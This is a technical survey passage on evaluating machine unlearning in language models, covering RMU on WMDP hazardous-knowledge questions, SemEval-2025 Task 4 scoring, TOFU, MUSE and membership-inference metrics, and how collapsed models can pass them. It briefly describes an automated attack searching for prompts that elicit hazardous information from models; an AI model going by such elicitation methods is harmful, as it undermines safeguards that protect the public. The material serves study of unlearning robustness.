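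The target itself can cause incoherence, though. If every token of a hazardous text has nearly the same activations at layer 7, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text is about. Dang, Pham and colleagues show in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that under this assumption, the scores for the next token cluster around values that don't depend on the question. They expected the model to be less confident and to give wrong or nonsensical answers. On 3,260 questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the highest token score did tend to be lower after RMU than before. A larger *c* removed more of the hazardous knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score.

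Those questions come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), where WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options and tests knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper's conference version contains 3,668 questions and also introduces RMU. The usual sign of success is accuracy near 25%, about what someone who knows nothing about the subject would score by guessing.

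A broken model also scores about 25%. The evaluator takes the highest-scoring letter among A, B, C and D as the model's answer, even if the model would never have written a letter. If the letter scores are noise, a quarter of the answers will be right on average. If the model always favours the same letter, it will also be right about a quarter of the time, as long as the correct answers are evenly spread across the four letters.

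In Dang and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, RMU reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions. The model's accuracy on MMLU, where a completely broken model would also score about 25%, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. The MMLU score shows that the damage is limited, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge of the hazardous topics or is unable to process questions about them.

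Li and colleagues' results with CUT, the method in an early version of their paper, are ambiguous in this way. CUT also pushes activations in a chosen direction. They used an automated attack to search for prompts that would elicit hazardous information. The attack succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but the model treated with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. They took this as a sign that the unlearning was robust. They also trained probes to recover the correct answers from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. Scrambled activations could explain both results just as well as missing knowledge. CUT also removed introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

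It is less clear how incoherent RMU models are in practice. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word or word fragment from the forget data can make them misbehave on an otherwise ordinary question. But in *RA$^2$* (2026), which tested short answers to general-knowledge questions preceded by WMDP text, none of the RMU model's answers were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. Models trained with gradient ascent or gradient difference gave such degenerate answers throughout. The RMU model's answers had a 28% overlap with the original model's, compared with 44% for the paper's own method. A fluent but wrong answer would pass the check for degenerate text, so RMU's damage may just be harder to spot.

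### Collapse as the method

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs loses variety until it gives nearly the same output every time. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, they argue that this collapse can be useful if it stays within the forget data. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, causes it deliberately, but only for the questions whose answers the model should forget.

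Suppose the question is the name of Harry Potter's owl. The model generates several answers, such as "Hedwig", "John" and "No idea". Answers score higher if they share less wording with the model's original answer. The method picks one at random, favouring high scores, and trains the model on it. It also trains the model on correct answers to questions in the retain set. Over many rounds, "Hedwig" becomes rarer among the generated answers and eventually disappears. The method never trains the model directly away from the correct answer, so it avoids the runaway term in gradient ascent.

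Scholten and colleagues prove that the answers' marks converge to the highest possible mark, with no remaining variation. The proof assumes that the model sometimes gives a top-scoring answer at the start, and that each round of training fits its target exactly, which real training only approximates.

Their evidence that the rest of the model stays intact comes partly from TOFU, where they removed 10% of the authors from three models. They tried 100 settings per method, and Partial Model Collapse gave the best combinations of forgetting and utility. It also had little effect on MMLU and on two sets of science questions. In a more direct test, they measured how likely the model was to produce words from the forget set in unrelated Wikipedia text. Compared with a model trained only on the retain set, NPO lowered these probabilities by 0.12 on average, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0. With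 Partial Model Collapse, the differences were small and centred on zero. This is good evidence that the model can still use ordinary words in ordinary contexts, although it doesn't measure the quality of long answers.

In multiple-choice questions about the forgotten authors, NPO also often made the correct answer so unlikely that an attacker could find it by choosing the least likely option, just as an attacker can reverse a detector with an AUC below 0.5. Scholten and colleagues didn't see this pattern with their own method.

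On the forget questions, Scholten and colleagues' models gave invented facts, gibberish or stock refusals. The models' general ability also dropped considerably at the moment of collapse, then recovered quickly, so a developer who stopped training at that moment would have a damaged model. The researchers aimed to remove information from the model's answers, and they leave open whether the result is closer to a retrained model. Such a selective collapse could make the forget set easier to detect. If the model gives stock refusals to forget questions and confident guesses to questions about people it has never seen, a detector could separate the two groups from the text alone, which it couldn't do if the whole model had collapsed.

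## Have broken models scored well in real evaluations?

Yes. In a 2025 unlearning competition, the entry with the highest score on the larger model had lost almost all its measurable general knowledge. It missed first place only because the organisers also required a minimum level of general ability. Broken models have scored well in other evaluations too, though in some cases the attack exposed the damage.

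### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval is a series of workshops that run competitions in language technology. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the LUME documents from the previous section: 393 invented stories, 405 invented biographies and 589 real biographies. The organisers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise all of them. Teams had to make the models forget roughly half of the documents and keep the rest.

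Teams submitted code, not finished models. A team that had every document could have cheated by training a fresh model on the retain set alone, so the organisers kept some documents private and ran each team's code on those. The organisers received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams.

They scored each resulting model in three ways. The task aggregate combines twelve results, which measure how well the model completes passages and answers questions for each kind of document in each set. Forget-set results count as one minus the score, so higher is always better. The organisers took the harmonic mean of the twelve, which is close to zero if any one of them is. The attack score is

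attack score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

The attack is the loss-based one from the LUME tests. Its score is 1 when the AUC is 0.5, and 0 when the AUC is 0 or 1. The third score is accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25. The final score is the plain average of the three.

A model that outputs noise would do quite well under this formula. It fails every retain-set test, so its task aggregate is 0, but its attack score is about 1 and its MMLU accuracy about 0.25, which gives an average of 0.42. The 7B model with no unlearning would get only 0.16, because it fails every forget-set test and the attack succeeds completely, so only its MMLU accuracy of 0.494 adds to its score. Falling from 0.494 to guessing on MMLU lowers a model's final score by just 0.08, while reducing the attack's AUC from 1 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.33.

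For the 7B model, Ramakrishna and colleagues accepted only entries with an MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. They wanted to keep out "trivial solutions" such as gradient ascent, which can score well on the other measures while ruining the model.

The table shows the official top five on the 7B model, the disqualified team SHA256, and the organisers' runs of four standard methods. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) lists the scores for the standard methods.

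| 7B entry | Task aggregate | Attack score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA (1st) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB (2nd) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU (3rd) | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| KL regularisation (standard method) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| Gradient ascent (standard method) | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
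| Mr. Snuffleupagus (4th) | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei (5th) | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| Gradient difference (standard method) | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| NPO (standard method) | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

SHA256 scored 0.005 higher than AILS-NTUA, although its MMLU accuracy was only 0.025 above guessing. Only the floor kept it from winning. A harmonic mean of the three scores would have put AILS-NTUA well ahead. Plain gradient ascent scored higher than the fourth-place team, although in the LUME tests it left the model answering questions with rows of question marks.

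### What was wrong with the SHA256 model?

The SHA256 model could still complete the retain-set documents and answer questions about them, so it wasn't producing noise. Its twelve results had a harmonic mean of 0.964, which means none of them can be below about 0.69. But it had lost the knowledge tested by MMLU, none of which was in the retain set.

The method explains how this could happen. Agrawal and Huang first looked for the layers that store facts about people. They asked the model about an invented person and added noise to its representation of the person's name, so that it no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The test pointed to layers 0 to 5. They trained only those layers with gradient difference, and increased the weight of the retain term whenever the loss on the retain set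 rose. This objective protects only the retain documents.

Agrawal and Huang blame overfitting, because the private data was about twice the size of the public data they had practised on. In their practice runs, the attack score seemed to rise with the damage to the model. Two versions with MMLU accuracy above 0.47 had attack scores of 0.010 or less, and two with accuracy of about 0.4 had attack scores of about 0.2. The submitted version, with MMLU accuracy of 0.275, had an attack score of 0.894. The data differed, so the comparison is loose, but the attack did not come close to failing in any of these runs where the model kept its general ability.

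The attack may have failed because the model was damaged and predicted all biographies badly, as with gradient ascent in the LUME tests. Or the model may really have forgotten the biographies.

SHA256 was probably not the only such case. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that just three teams had high attack scores on the 7B model. Of these, only AILS-NTUA is in the official top five. Any team that passed the MMLU floor with an attack score above 0.61 would have had a final score of at least 0.327, enough to beat the fifth-place team. So if "high" means above 0.61, the other two teams must both have fallen below the floor.

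Even the winner's model had some damage. Its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 0.494 to 0.443, about a fifth of the way to guessing. On the retain set, it scored only 0.493 for completing stories and 0.556 for completing real biographies. Ramakrishna and colleagues also mention a report that it generates garbage tokens on certain prompts. An MMLU floor excludes the worst models, but a damaged model can still pass it. Most 7B entries scored above the floor, and the organisers suspect that teams had tuned their methods to stop just before reaching it.

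### The 1B model had no floor

The organisers set no MMLU floor for the 1B model because its accuracy was near chance even before unlearning. SHA256 came second on that model with a final score of 0.652, behind AILS-NTUA's 0.688. The top five all had MMLU accuracies between 0.242 and 0.250, so the third component of the final score was nearly the same for all five and couldn't reveal a broken model.

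Agrawal and Huang write that their 1B model kept 88% of its original MMLU accuracy. The original accuracy was about 0.27, so a program that picked letters at random would have scored 93% of that. A percentage of the original score means little when that score is so close to chance. To rule out broken models, an evaluator needs a test on which the original model scores well above chance.

Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, show what a team could have gained by ignoring the damage to its model. Their method minimises 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss on the forget set. Unlike the gradient ascent objective, 1/*L* cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent divided by *L*², so the steps get smaller as the loss rises. They tested the method on the public data with and without ordinary training on the retain set.

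| 1B model | Attack score | Task aggregate | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting only | 0.993 | 0.408 | 0.229 | 0.543 |
| Forgetting, with long answers split into shorter ones | 0.989 | 0.421 | 0.229 | 0.547 |
| The same, with retain-set training | 0.593 | 0.395 | 0.275 | 0.421 |

The two runs without retain-set training had the highest final scores in this comparison, mainly because the attack failed almost completely. Sun and Li discarded them because their MMLU scores dropped. The rules for the 1B model did not require this, and a team that simply maximised the official formula would have kept both runs.

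The MMLU scores suggest how badly these models had failed. Four forgetting-only runs, with different training lengths and data preparation, all scored exactly 0.229, as they would if they had all chosen the same letter for every question. Gradient ascent and KL regularisation also had identical scores on the 7B model, at 0.269, possibly for the same reason.

### Eleven methods on four measures

The SemEval attack used the model's loss, whereas Tiwary and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only the model's output text. They compared eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and MUSE, the benchmark of books and news. They scored each method on forgetting, retention, leakage and auditability, which is the model owner's ability to show that the deletion took place.

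Their retain score measures whether the model's answers still contain the right facts. For each retain-set question, they take the content words and numbers in the correct answer and remove any that already appear in the question. The score is the share of the remaining words that the model's answer includes. If the question is what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the model gets credit for "historical" and "fiction" but not for repeating her name. A score of 0 means none of the expected words appeared in any answer.

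To measure leakage, they took questions about forgotten authors and made a comparison set by swapping in the names and details of authors that the model had never seen. The attacker scores each answer by how odd it looks, using checks for refusals and for repeated phrases. It ranks all the answers on each check and gives each answer its highest rank. The AUC is the probability that an answer about a forgotten author looks odder than one about a new author, and the leakage score is

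leakage score = min(2 · (1 − AUC), 1)

Higher scores are better. The score is 1 when the attack performs at chance and 0 when it separates the two groups perfectly. The formula also gives a 1 to any AUC below 0.5, which is a weakness because an attacker could reverse the rule and beat chance.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 10% of the TOFU authors removed, ranking the methods by leakage score alone would put the six damaged models ahead of all five that kept their knowledge of the other authors. The six damaged models had the lowest retain scores, from 0.016 to 0.604, and leakage scores of at least 0.866. The other five had retain scores above 0.9 and leakage scores between 0.426 and 0.710.

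RMU is one method that retained well but leaked. On this model, it had a retain score of 0.993 and a leakage score of 0.476, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. In sample answers about forgotten authors, it produced broken sentences and repeated a name over and over. An attacker can easily tell such answers from normal sentences about new authors.

The split is less clear on the smaller models. The most extreme cases are below, along with some from gradient difference that showed the opposite pattern. CEU, or cross-entropy unlearning, lowers the probability of the correct tokens and, like gradient ascent, has an objective with no lower bound. The audit AUC measures how well the model's owner can separate the forget set from the retain set by comparing the original and unlearned models' token probabilities.

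| Method | Model and data | Retain score | Leakage score | Audit AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 8B, TOFU | 0.016 | 0.910 | 0.968 |
| RMU | 7B, MUSE books | 0.000 | 0.894 | 0.529 |
| Gradient ascent | 1B, TOFU | 0.000 | 0.928 | 0.555 |
| CEU | 1B, TOFU | 0.002 | 0.952 | 0.536 |
| Gradient difference | 3B, TOFU | 0.245 | 0.306 | 1.000 |
| Gradient difference | 1B, TOFU | 0.168 | 0.444 | 1.000 |

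RMU on the MUSE books, and gradient ascent and CEU on the 1B model, are the clearest examples of collapsed models passing the test. Their answers contained almost none of the expected facts, and the attacker scored close to chance. Even the owner, who had both models, could barely separate the forget set from the retain set, although Tiwary and colleagues report the best result from four ways of comparing the models. We would expect this from the independence argument. Tiwary and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse for gradient ascent and CEU on TOFU by stopping them after 1 to 2.5 passes over the data instead of the usual 10.

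Gradient difference on the 8B model is a more complicated case. It did well on forgetting (0.968), leakage (0.910) and auditability (0.968), and badly only on retention (0.016). But the high audit AUC means that the model's token probabilities still differed between the forget and retain sets. Tiwary and colleagues also mention that the check for repeated phrases, used alone, detects gradient difference on TOFU with an AUC above 0.97, though they don't tie that figure to one model size. If it holds for the 8B model, a simpler attack would have succeeded, and the model passed only because combining several checks hid the difference.

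A high leakage score can also fail to distinguish a broken model from a healthy one that has forgotten little. Tiwary and colleagues ran the same comparison on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people. On the 3B model with the largest forget set, all eleven methods got a perfect leakage score of 1.000. They included CEU, whose model had lost nearly everything (its retain score was 0.072), and another method whose model's answers still contained about three quarters of the facts it was supposed to forget.

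The four scores together expose these models, because the retain column shows which ones are useless. Reading the leakage column by itself, or averaging the columns as SemEval did, can hide that a model is broken.

### Cases where the attack found the damage

On the 3B model, gradient difference left the attacker an advantage of 0.37, the largest of any method in that test. When asked about a forgotten author's teaching posts, writing style or full name, the gradient difference model repeated the word "Literature" 200 times. Its retain score of 0.245 is poor but well above zero, so it still gave some sensible answers about other authors. Although the model was too broken to be of much use, its damage was uneven enough for an attacker to notice.

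Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, also detected the failure of gradient difference. They built a software framework for unlearning research and used it to rank eight methods on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their privacy score combines four membership inference attacks and measures how closely each attack's result on the unlearned model matches its result on a retrained one. Their utility score combines performance on questions outside the forget set with a check for gibberish in answers related to the forget set, both relative to the original model.

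| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

Gradient difference ranked last of the eight. Its forgetting score far exceeded the retrained model's 0.31, and the membership attacks detected this. When Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the ranking, gradient difference moved from last place to first, with a score of 0.87. The membership attacks were therefore the only part of this evaluation that counted heavily against an over-unlearned model.

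How the scores were combined also mattered. With a plain average like SemEval's, gradient difference would have come second with 0.59, behind SimNPO with 0.65. Its near-zero privacy score would have taken away no more than a third of the total.

This result doesn't show that the attacks would catch a collapsed model. Gradient difference kept 79% of the original utility, and no method in the ranking kept less than RMU's 61%. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials and kept the version with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. A completely broken version would have had near-zero utility and been rejected before anyone ran the attacks.

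In these evaluations, collapsed models often pass the attack, but not always. The models that passed most clearly had retain scores near zero, and even the owner could see little difference between their results on the forget and retain sets. Models trained with gradient difference failed when they had kept part of their knowledge. These results fit the theory, but few completely collapsed models have published attack scores, and most of those come from two benchmarks and the SemEval data.

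### Why there is so little evidence on broken models

One reason is that researchers often remove broken models before studying how well their tests work. Dorna and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of this kind, covering twelve measures of unlearning. They first checked whether each measure could separate 30 models trained on the forget-set facts from 30 trained without them. An attack based on the loss separated them with an AUC of 0.93. But all 60 were healthy models, produced by ordinary training with different data and settings, so this result doesn't show whether the attack can tell a model that never learned the facts from one that can no longer express anything.

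They then took about 400 unlearned models and tested whether each measure's result held up after further changes. They retrained the models briefly on the forget set, to see how fast the knowledge returned, and compressed their weights to 4-bit precision, which shouldn't teach a model anything. For these tests, they dropped every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility, on the grounds that nobody would use it. When they repeated the compression test without this filter, the measures became less reliable. The filter is reasonable for comparing models that a developer might release, but an evaluator who receives a model without knowing its condition can't assume that someone has already applied it.

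Hayes and colleagues also dropped failed runs from their study of stronger attacks. The two studies are among the most careful tests of membership inference in unlearning, but because of these exclusions they provide little evidence about how often a broken model would pass.

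## Does comparison with a retrained model exclude broken models?

Comparison with a retrained model can exclude broken models if the evaluator compares the two models' outputs. Many measures compare something narrower, often a single attack score from each model, and a broken model can match a retrained one on that.

A retrained model provides a target that evaluators could not guess. Its attack score need not be 0.5, as the mismatched book excerpts in BookMIA showed, and its accuracy on the forget set is also hard to predict. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained image classifiers without their forget sets. The retrained models still labelled 59.5% of the forget images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on CIFAR-100. They scored 90.7% and 67.4% on ordinary test images, so the forget sets probably contained many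 unusual pictures. Neither 0% nor the test accuracy would have been the right target for accuracy on the forget set.

Comparison with a working retrained model should also make a broken model obvious. In the running example, the retrained model has losses of about 0.8 to 1.8, while the uniform model has a loss of 10.8 on everything. Whether an evaluator notices depends on how the measure uses those losses, so it helps to calculate the score each measure would give a model that has uniform outputs or one that prints the same text for every prompt.

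### PrivLeak

PrivLeak is the privacy score in MUSE, the benchmark of books and news articles. It uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least likely words in a text, because a text from the training data tends to contain few words that surprise the model. *GROM* (2026) gives the formula as

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

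Both AUCs compare the forget set with held-out texts, and the metric's target is 0. Shi, Lee and colleagues, who created MUSE, take a large negative value as evidence that the model still remembers the forget set, and a large positive value as evidence of over-unlearning. For these signs to be correct, the AUC must measure how often a forget text looks *less* familiar than an unseen one, so the original model's AUC of 0.94 in the running example becomes 0.06. If the two groups match, so that the retrained model scores 0.5, the values are as follows.

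| Model | AUC, counted this way | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | −88 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 0 |
| Over-unlearned (forget losses of 2.2 to 3.0) | 1 | +100 |
| Uniform outputs | 0.5 | 0 |

PrivLeak is good at exposing damage confined to the forget set. *GROM* reports values above 100 on the news articles for both NPO and gradient difference. An AUC can't exceed 1, so a value above 100 requires the retrained model's AUC to be below 0.5, which suggests that the forget and held-out articles don't match perfectly.

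The mismatch gives only a little protection against collapsed models. If the retrained model scored 0.45, a uniform model would get a PrivLeak of +11 instead of 0. Better matched data would remove this protection.

A PrivLeak near zero therefore needs to be read alongside a utility score. *GROM*'s own unlearning method scores −3.80 on the news articles and −0.22 on the books, and these values could in principle come from a good model or a ruined one. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) tracked models on this benchmark as they unlearned the books, and those trained with gradient ascent or a variant of NPO did eventually lose nearly all their knowledge of the retain set. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying attack's results can vary a lot between random samples of the data, so small differences in PrivLeak may also mean little.

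### The cryptographic-game metric

Adjusting for the retrained model's score can fail even when no model is broken. Tu and colleagues show this with six data points, three in the forget set and three unseen. An attack on the retrained model estimates the probability that each point belongs to the forget set and flags those at 0.5 or above.

| Example | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
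| Attack's estimate | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose a flawed unlearning method leaves traces that raise the estimate for every forget example by 0.1, and a worse method raises it by 0.2. If the forget set is D, E and F, neither increase moves any estimate across 0.5. The attack is right about four of the six examples on the retrained model and on both flawed ones, so subtracting the retrained model's accuracy makes both methods look perfect. If the forget set is A, B and C, the attack gets two right on the retrained model, three on the flawed one and four on the worse one.

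Their solution is a variant of the membership game that Hayes and colleagues describe, with a scoring rule borrowed from cryptography. A random split divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. The adversary receives the unlearned model and a source of examples, rather than a single example. The source draws either only from the forget set or only from the test set, and the adversary has to say which.

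For each split, the difference is the probability that the adversary answers "forget" when the source is the forget set, minus the probability that it gives that answer when the source is the test set. The advantage is the absolute value of the average difference over all possible splits. Unlearning quality is one minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve.

Training a model for every split is infeasible, so Tu and colleagues use two splits. They run the game once, swap the forget and test sets, run it again, and average the two signed differences. In the six-example case, the retrained model gets −1/3 on one split and +1/3 on the other, which average to zero. The two flawed methods average 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, whichever examples start in the forget set. The qualities are therefore 1 for the retrained model and 5/6 and 2/3 for the flawed methods, which is the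 correct order.

The exchange is essential because, with two unrelated splits, an adversary could memorise a list of the examples that fall in the same set both times. It would then have an advantage of 1 against any method, including retraining.

Tu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for certified removal, a property modelled on differential privacy. It requires the distributions of unlearned and retrained models to be close, with parameters ε and δ that measure how close. The advantage is then at most

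2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1))

With δ = 0, this bound is 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε = 1. It reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and guarantees nothing for larger ε.

A broken model can get a perfect score in this game. The proof that retraining scores perfectly requires only that retraining use neither the forget set nor the test set. Discarding the model and returning one with random weights also uses neither set, so by the same proof this procedure has an unlearning quality of exactly 1 against every adversary. Tu and colleagues don't discuss this case, though they do treat a model's usefulness as a separate property that must be measured separately.

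Their experiments show a milder version of the effect. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with no unlearning at all had a quality of 0.587, the best approximate method had 0.888 and retraining had 0.993. When they trained the classifier with differential privacy at ε = 50, doing nothing scored 0.972. The noise added in training had left less in the model for an attack to find. The score rises as that information disappears, whatever happens to the model's accuracy. (The guarantee above can't explain the result, since 50 is far beyond 1.1.)

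### TOFU's forget quality

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed a more direct comparison in *TOFU*, a benchmark about invented authors. They fine-tuned a second copy of the language model on the retain set alone and compared its answers on the forget set with the unlearned model's.

For each question, they calculate a truth ratio. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the correct answer, historical fiction, and five wrong answers in the same format, such as romance. The ratio is

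*R* = (average over the wrong answers of *P*(answer | question)^(1/length)) / *P*(paraphrase | question)^(1/length)

Raising each probability to the power of one over the answer's length in tokens gives an average probability per token, so that long answers don't count as unlikely just for being long. A model that retains information about the author might give the paraphrase 0.4 per token and the wrong answers 0.1, which makes the ratio 0.25. A model without that information would have a ratio nearer 1.

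Each model now has one truth ratio for every forget question. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of ratios. For any value *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of a model's ratios at or below *x*. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two models' *F*(*x*) at any *x*. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality, and a high value counts as strong forgetting.

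But a high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and with few questions the test can miss a large one. The smallest TOFU forget set has 2 authors and 40 questions. Under Maini and colleagues' formula, *D* must exceed 0.30 on that set before the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. A *D* of 0.10 is enough on the largest forget set, which has 400 questions, so the same unlearned model could pass on 40 questions and fail on 400.

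A model that gives every token the same probability would fail this test. Its truth ratio is exactly 1 on every question, so its *F*(*x*) jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. However the retrained model's ratios are distributed around 1, the largest gap between the two models' *F*(*x*) is at least 0.5, which gives a p-value below 0.0001 even with 40 questions.

Maini and colleagues got a similar result when they compared a model with random weights to retrained models. The p-values on the forget questions ranged from about 0.0005 for the smallest forget set to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the largest. These low values are odd, because the paper lists a high p-value for this comparison as something the test should produce, and elsewhere warns that random models can pass.

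Their warning does apply to models that produce gibberish. The truth ratio depends only on the relative probabilities of six prepared answers. If damage makes all six a billion times less likely per token, the ratio doesn't change, although the model will now never give any of them. The model could assign nearly all of its probability to repeating one word and still have the same truth ratios as the retrained model.

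In the original experiments, the models stayed useful on the smallest forget set, but none reached a p-value of 0.05. On the larger sets, some models trained with gradient ascent nearly matched the retrained model in forget quality, but the models with high forget quality had become unusable. Some began producing gibberish after two passes over the data. When asked about an invented author's plans, one began a normal sentence and then repeated the word "running".

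Maini and colleagues reply that such models have low utility, so anyone who looks at both scores will reject them. Their utility score is demanding, a harmonic mean of nine results on the retain set, real authors and general facts. But none of the nine comes from the forget questions, so both scores can look good for a model that is broken on exactly the questions it was supposed to forget. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used a method called inverted hinge loss to remove 10% of the authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The resulting model had nearly ideal scores on both forget quality and utility, but it answered a question about a forgotten author's father with "the the the the".

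The choice of prepared answers matters too. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, and report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so that 0 is ideal. It improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which looks like progress, although a p-value that low still fails the test. Yet the model reproduced the original answers to the sample questions word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases in the truth ratio with those original answers, the score fell to −31.05. (They say the logarithm is to base 10, but 40 questions per model can't produce a p-value as small as 10⁻³¹, so they may have used natural logarithms or pooled several runs. The drop is large in any case.)

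### Comparing whole output distributions

Cho and colleagues propose to drop the prepared answers and let each model generate its own. Their measure, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), is

FADE = average over the retrained model's answers of log(*p*ᵣ / *p*ᵤ) + average over the unlearned model's answers of log(*p*ᵤ / *p*ᵣ)

where *p*ᵣ and *p*ᵤ are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to the same answer. Each average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so FADE is zero if the models have the same output distribution and positive otherwise. In practice, they draw 100 answers per question from each model.

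Broken models score very badly on this measure. For example, the retrained model might give a ten-token answer a negative log-probability of 4. The uniform model gives it 10 × 10.8 = 108, so this answer contributes about 104 to the first average. A model that always prints the same text gives every other answer a probability of zero, which makes the first average infinite.

The table shows Cho and colleagues' results for the question about the forgotten author's father. One likely guess from a retrained model was that he is "a professional videographer". The middle column gives each model's negative log-probability for that guess, and the last column gives the retrained model's negative log-probability for the unlearned model's own answer. Lower numbers mean more likely answers.

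| Model | Videographer answer | The model's own answer | Retrained model's value for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrained models | 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4 | Plausible guesses | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1,856 | "narratives", repeated | 152 |
| Gradient difference | 1,520 | "and", repeated | 89 |
| Inverted hinge loss | 181.6 | "the", repeated | 89 |
| NPO | 25.1 | A few sensible words, then gibberish | 420 |
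| Direct preference optimisation | 14.4 | A refusal | 72 |

The retrained models were trained without the answer, but they still output a believable profession, and models from different training runs tend to output similar ones. Cho and colleagues therefore compute FADE between retrained models that differ only in their random seeds, and take the result as the lowest value that unlearning could realistically reach. None of the five unlearning methods came close to this value on TOFU. Under gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE rose as unlearning went on.

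They found the same with image generators made to forget the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. The usual score is the share of generated images that a classifier does not assign to the forgotten style. A generator that produces static would probably score well. EDiff, a real unlearning method, scored 98% to 100%, but the classifier's accuracy on its images in other styles fell from 98% to between 66% and 76%. FADE rose from 84–108 before unlearning to 328–342 afterwards. Between two retrained generators, it was below 2.

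In those figures, the generators that had forgotten nothing were closer to the reference than any of the unlearned ones, so an evaluator can't tell from a high FADE whether the model still has the data or has been damaged. A low FADE on both the forget and retain sets would be strong evidence against both problems, but no method has achieved this so far.

FADE needs each model's probabilities, which a company may not reveal. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to compare two models from their text alone in *Model Equality Testing*. Their aim was to check whether a company that sells access to a language model is really running the version it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts to both models and calculates

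(average similarity within model A's samples) + (average similarity within model B's samples) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

This quantity is called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Similarity could be, for example, the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. If a healthy model's answers to a prompt have an average similarity of 0.3 with each other, two identical healthy models score 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If one model instead always prints "the the the", its samples have a similarity of 1 with each other and perhaps 0.05 with the healthy model's answers, so the score is 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. Shuffling the samples between the two models many times shows how large a score chance alone would produce. A constant model should fail with a handful of samples. As with forget quality, a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none. To show that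 the models are equivalent, the evaluator has to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference that counts as negligible, before running the test.

### Separate attacks for leakage and distance

Naderloui and colleagues keep the membership inference attack but split it in two. Their framework, RULI, measures privacy leakage and distance from retraining separately, whereas U-LiRA, the per-example attack from Hayes and colleagues, uses one comparison for both.

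RULI begins with 90 shadow models, trained so that each target image is in the training data of some models and absent from others. The attacker then unlearns part of the data and records how confident the models are about each image in three situations:

- the model trained on the image and then unlearned it
- the model never trained on the image but unlearned other images
- the model never trained on the image and unlearned nothing, like a retrained model

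The leakage attack compares the unlearned model's confidence on an image with the confidence typical of the first two situations. The distance attack compares the first situation with the third. It receives the unlearned model's output for a forgotten image, and the output of a model that has unlearned nothing for an image that was never in the data. Each attack picks the more likely explanation, and random guessing would be right half the time.

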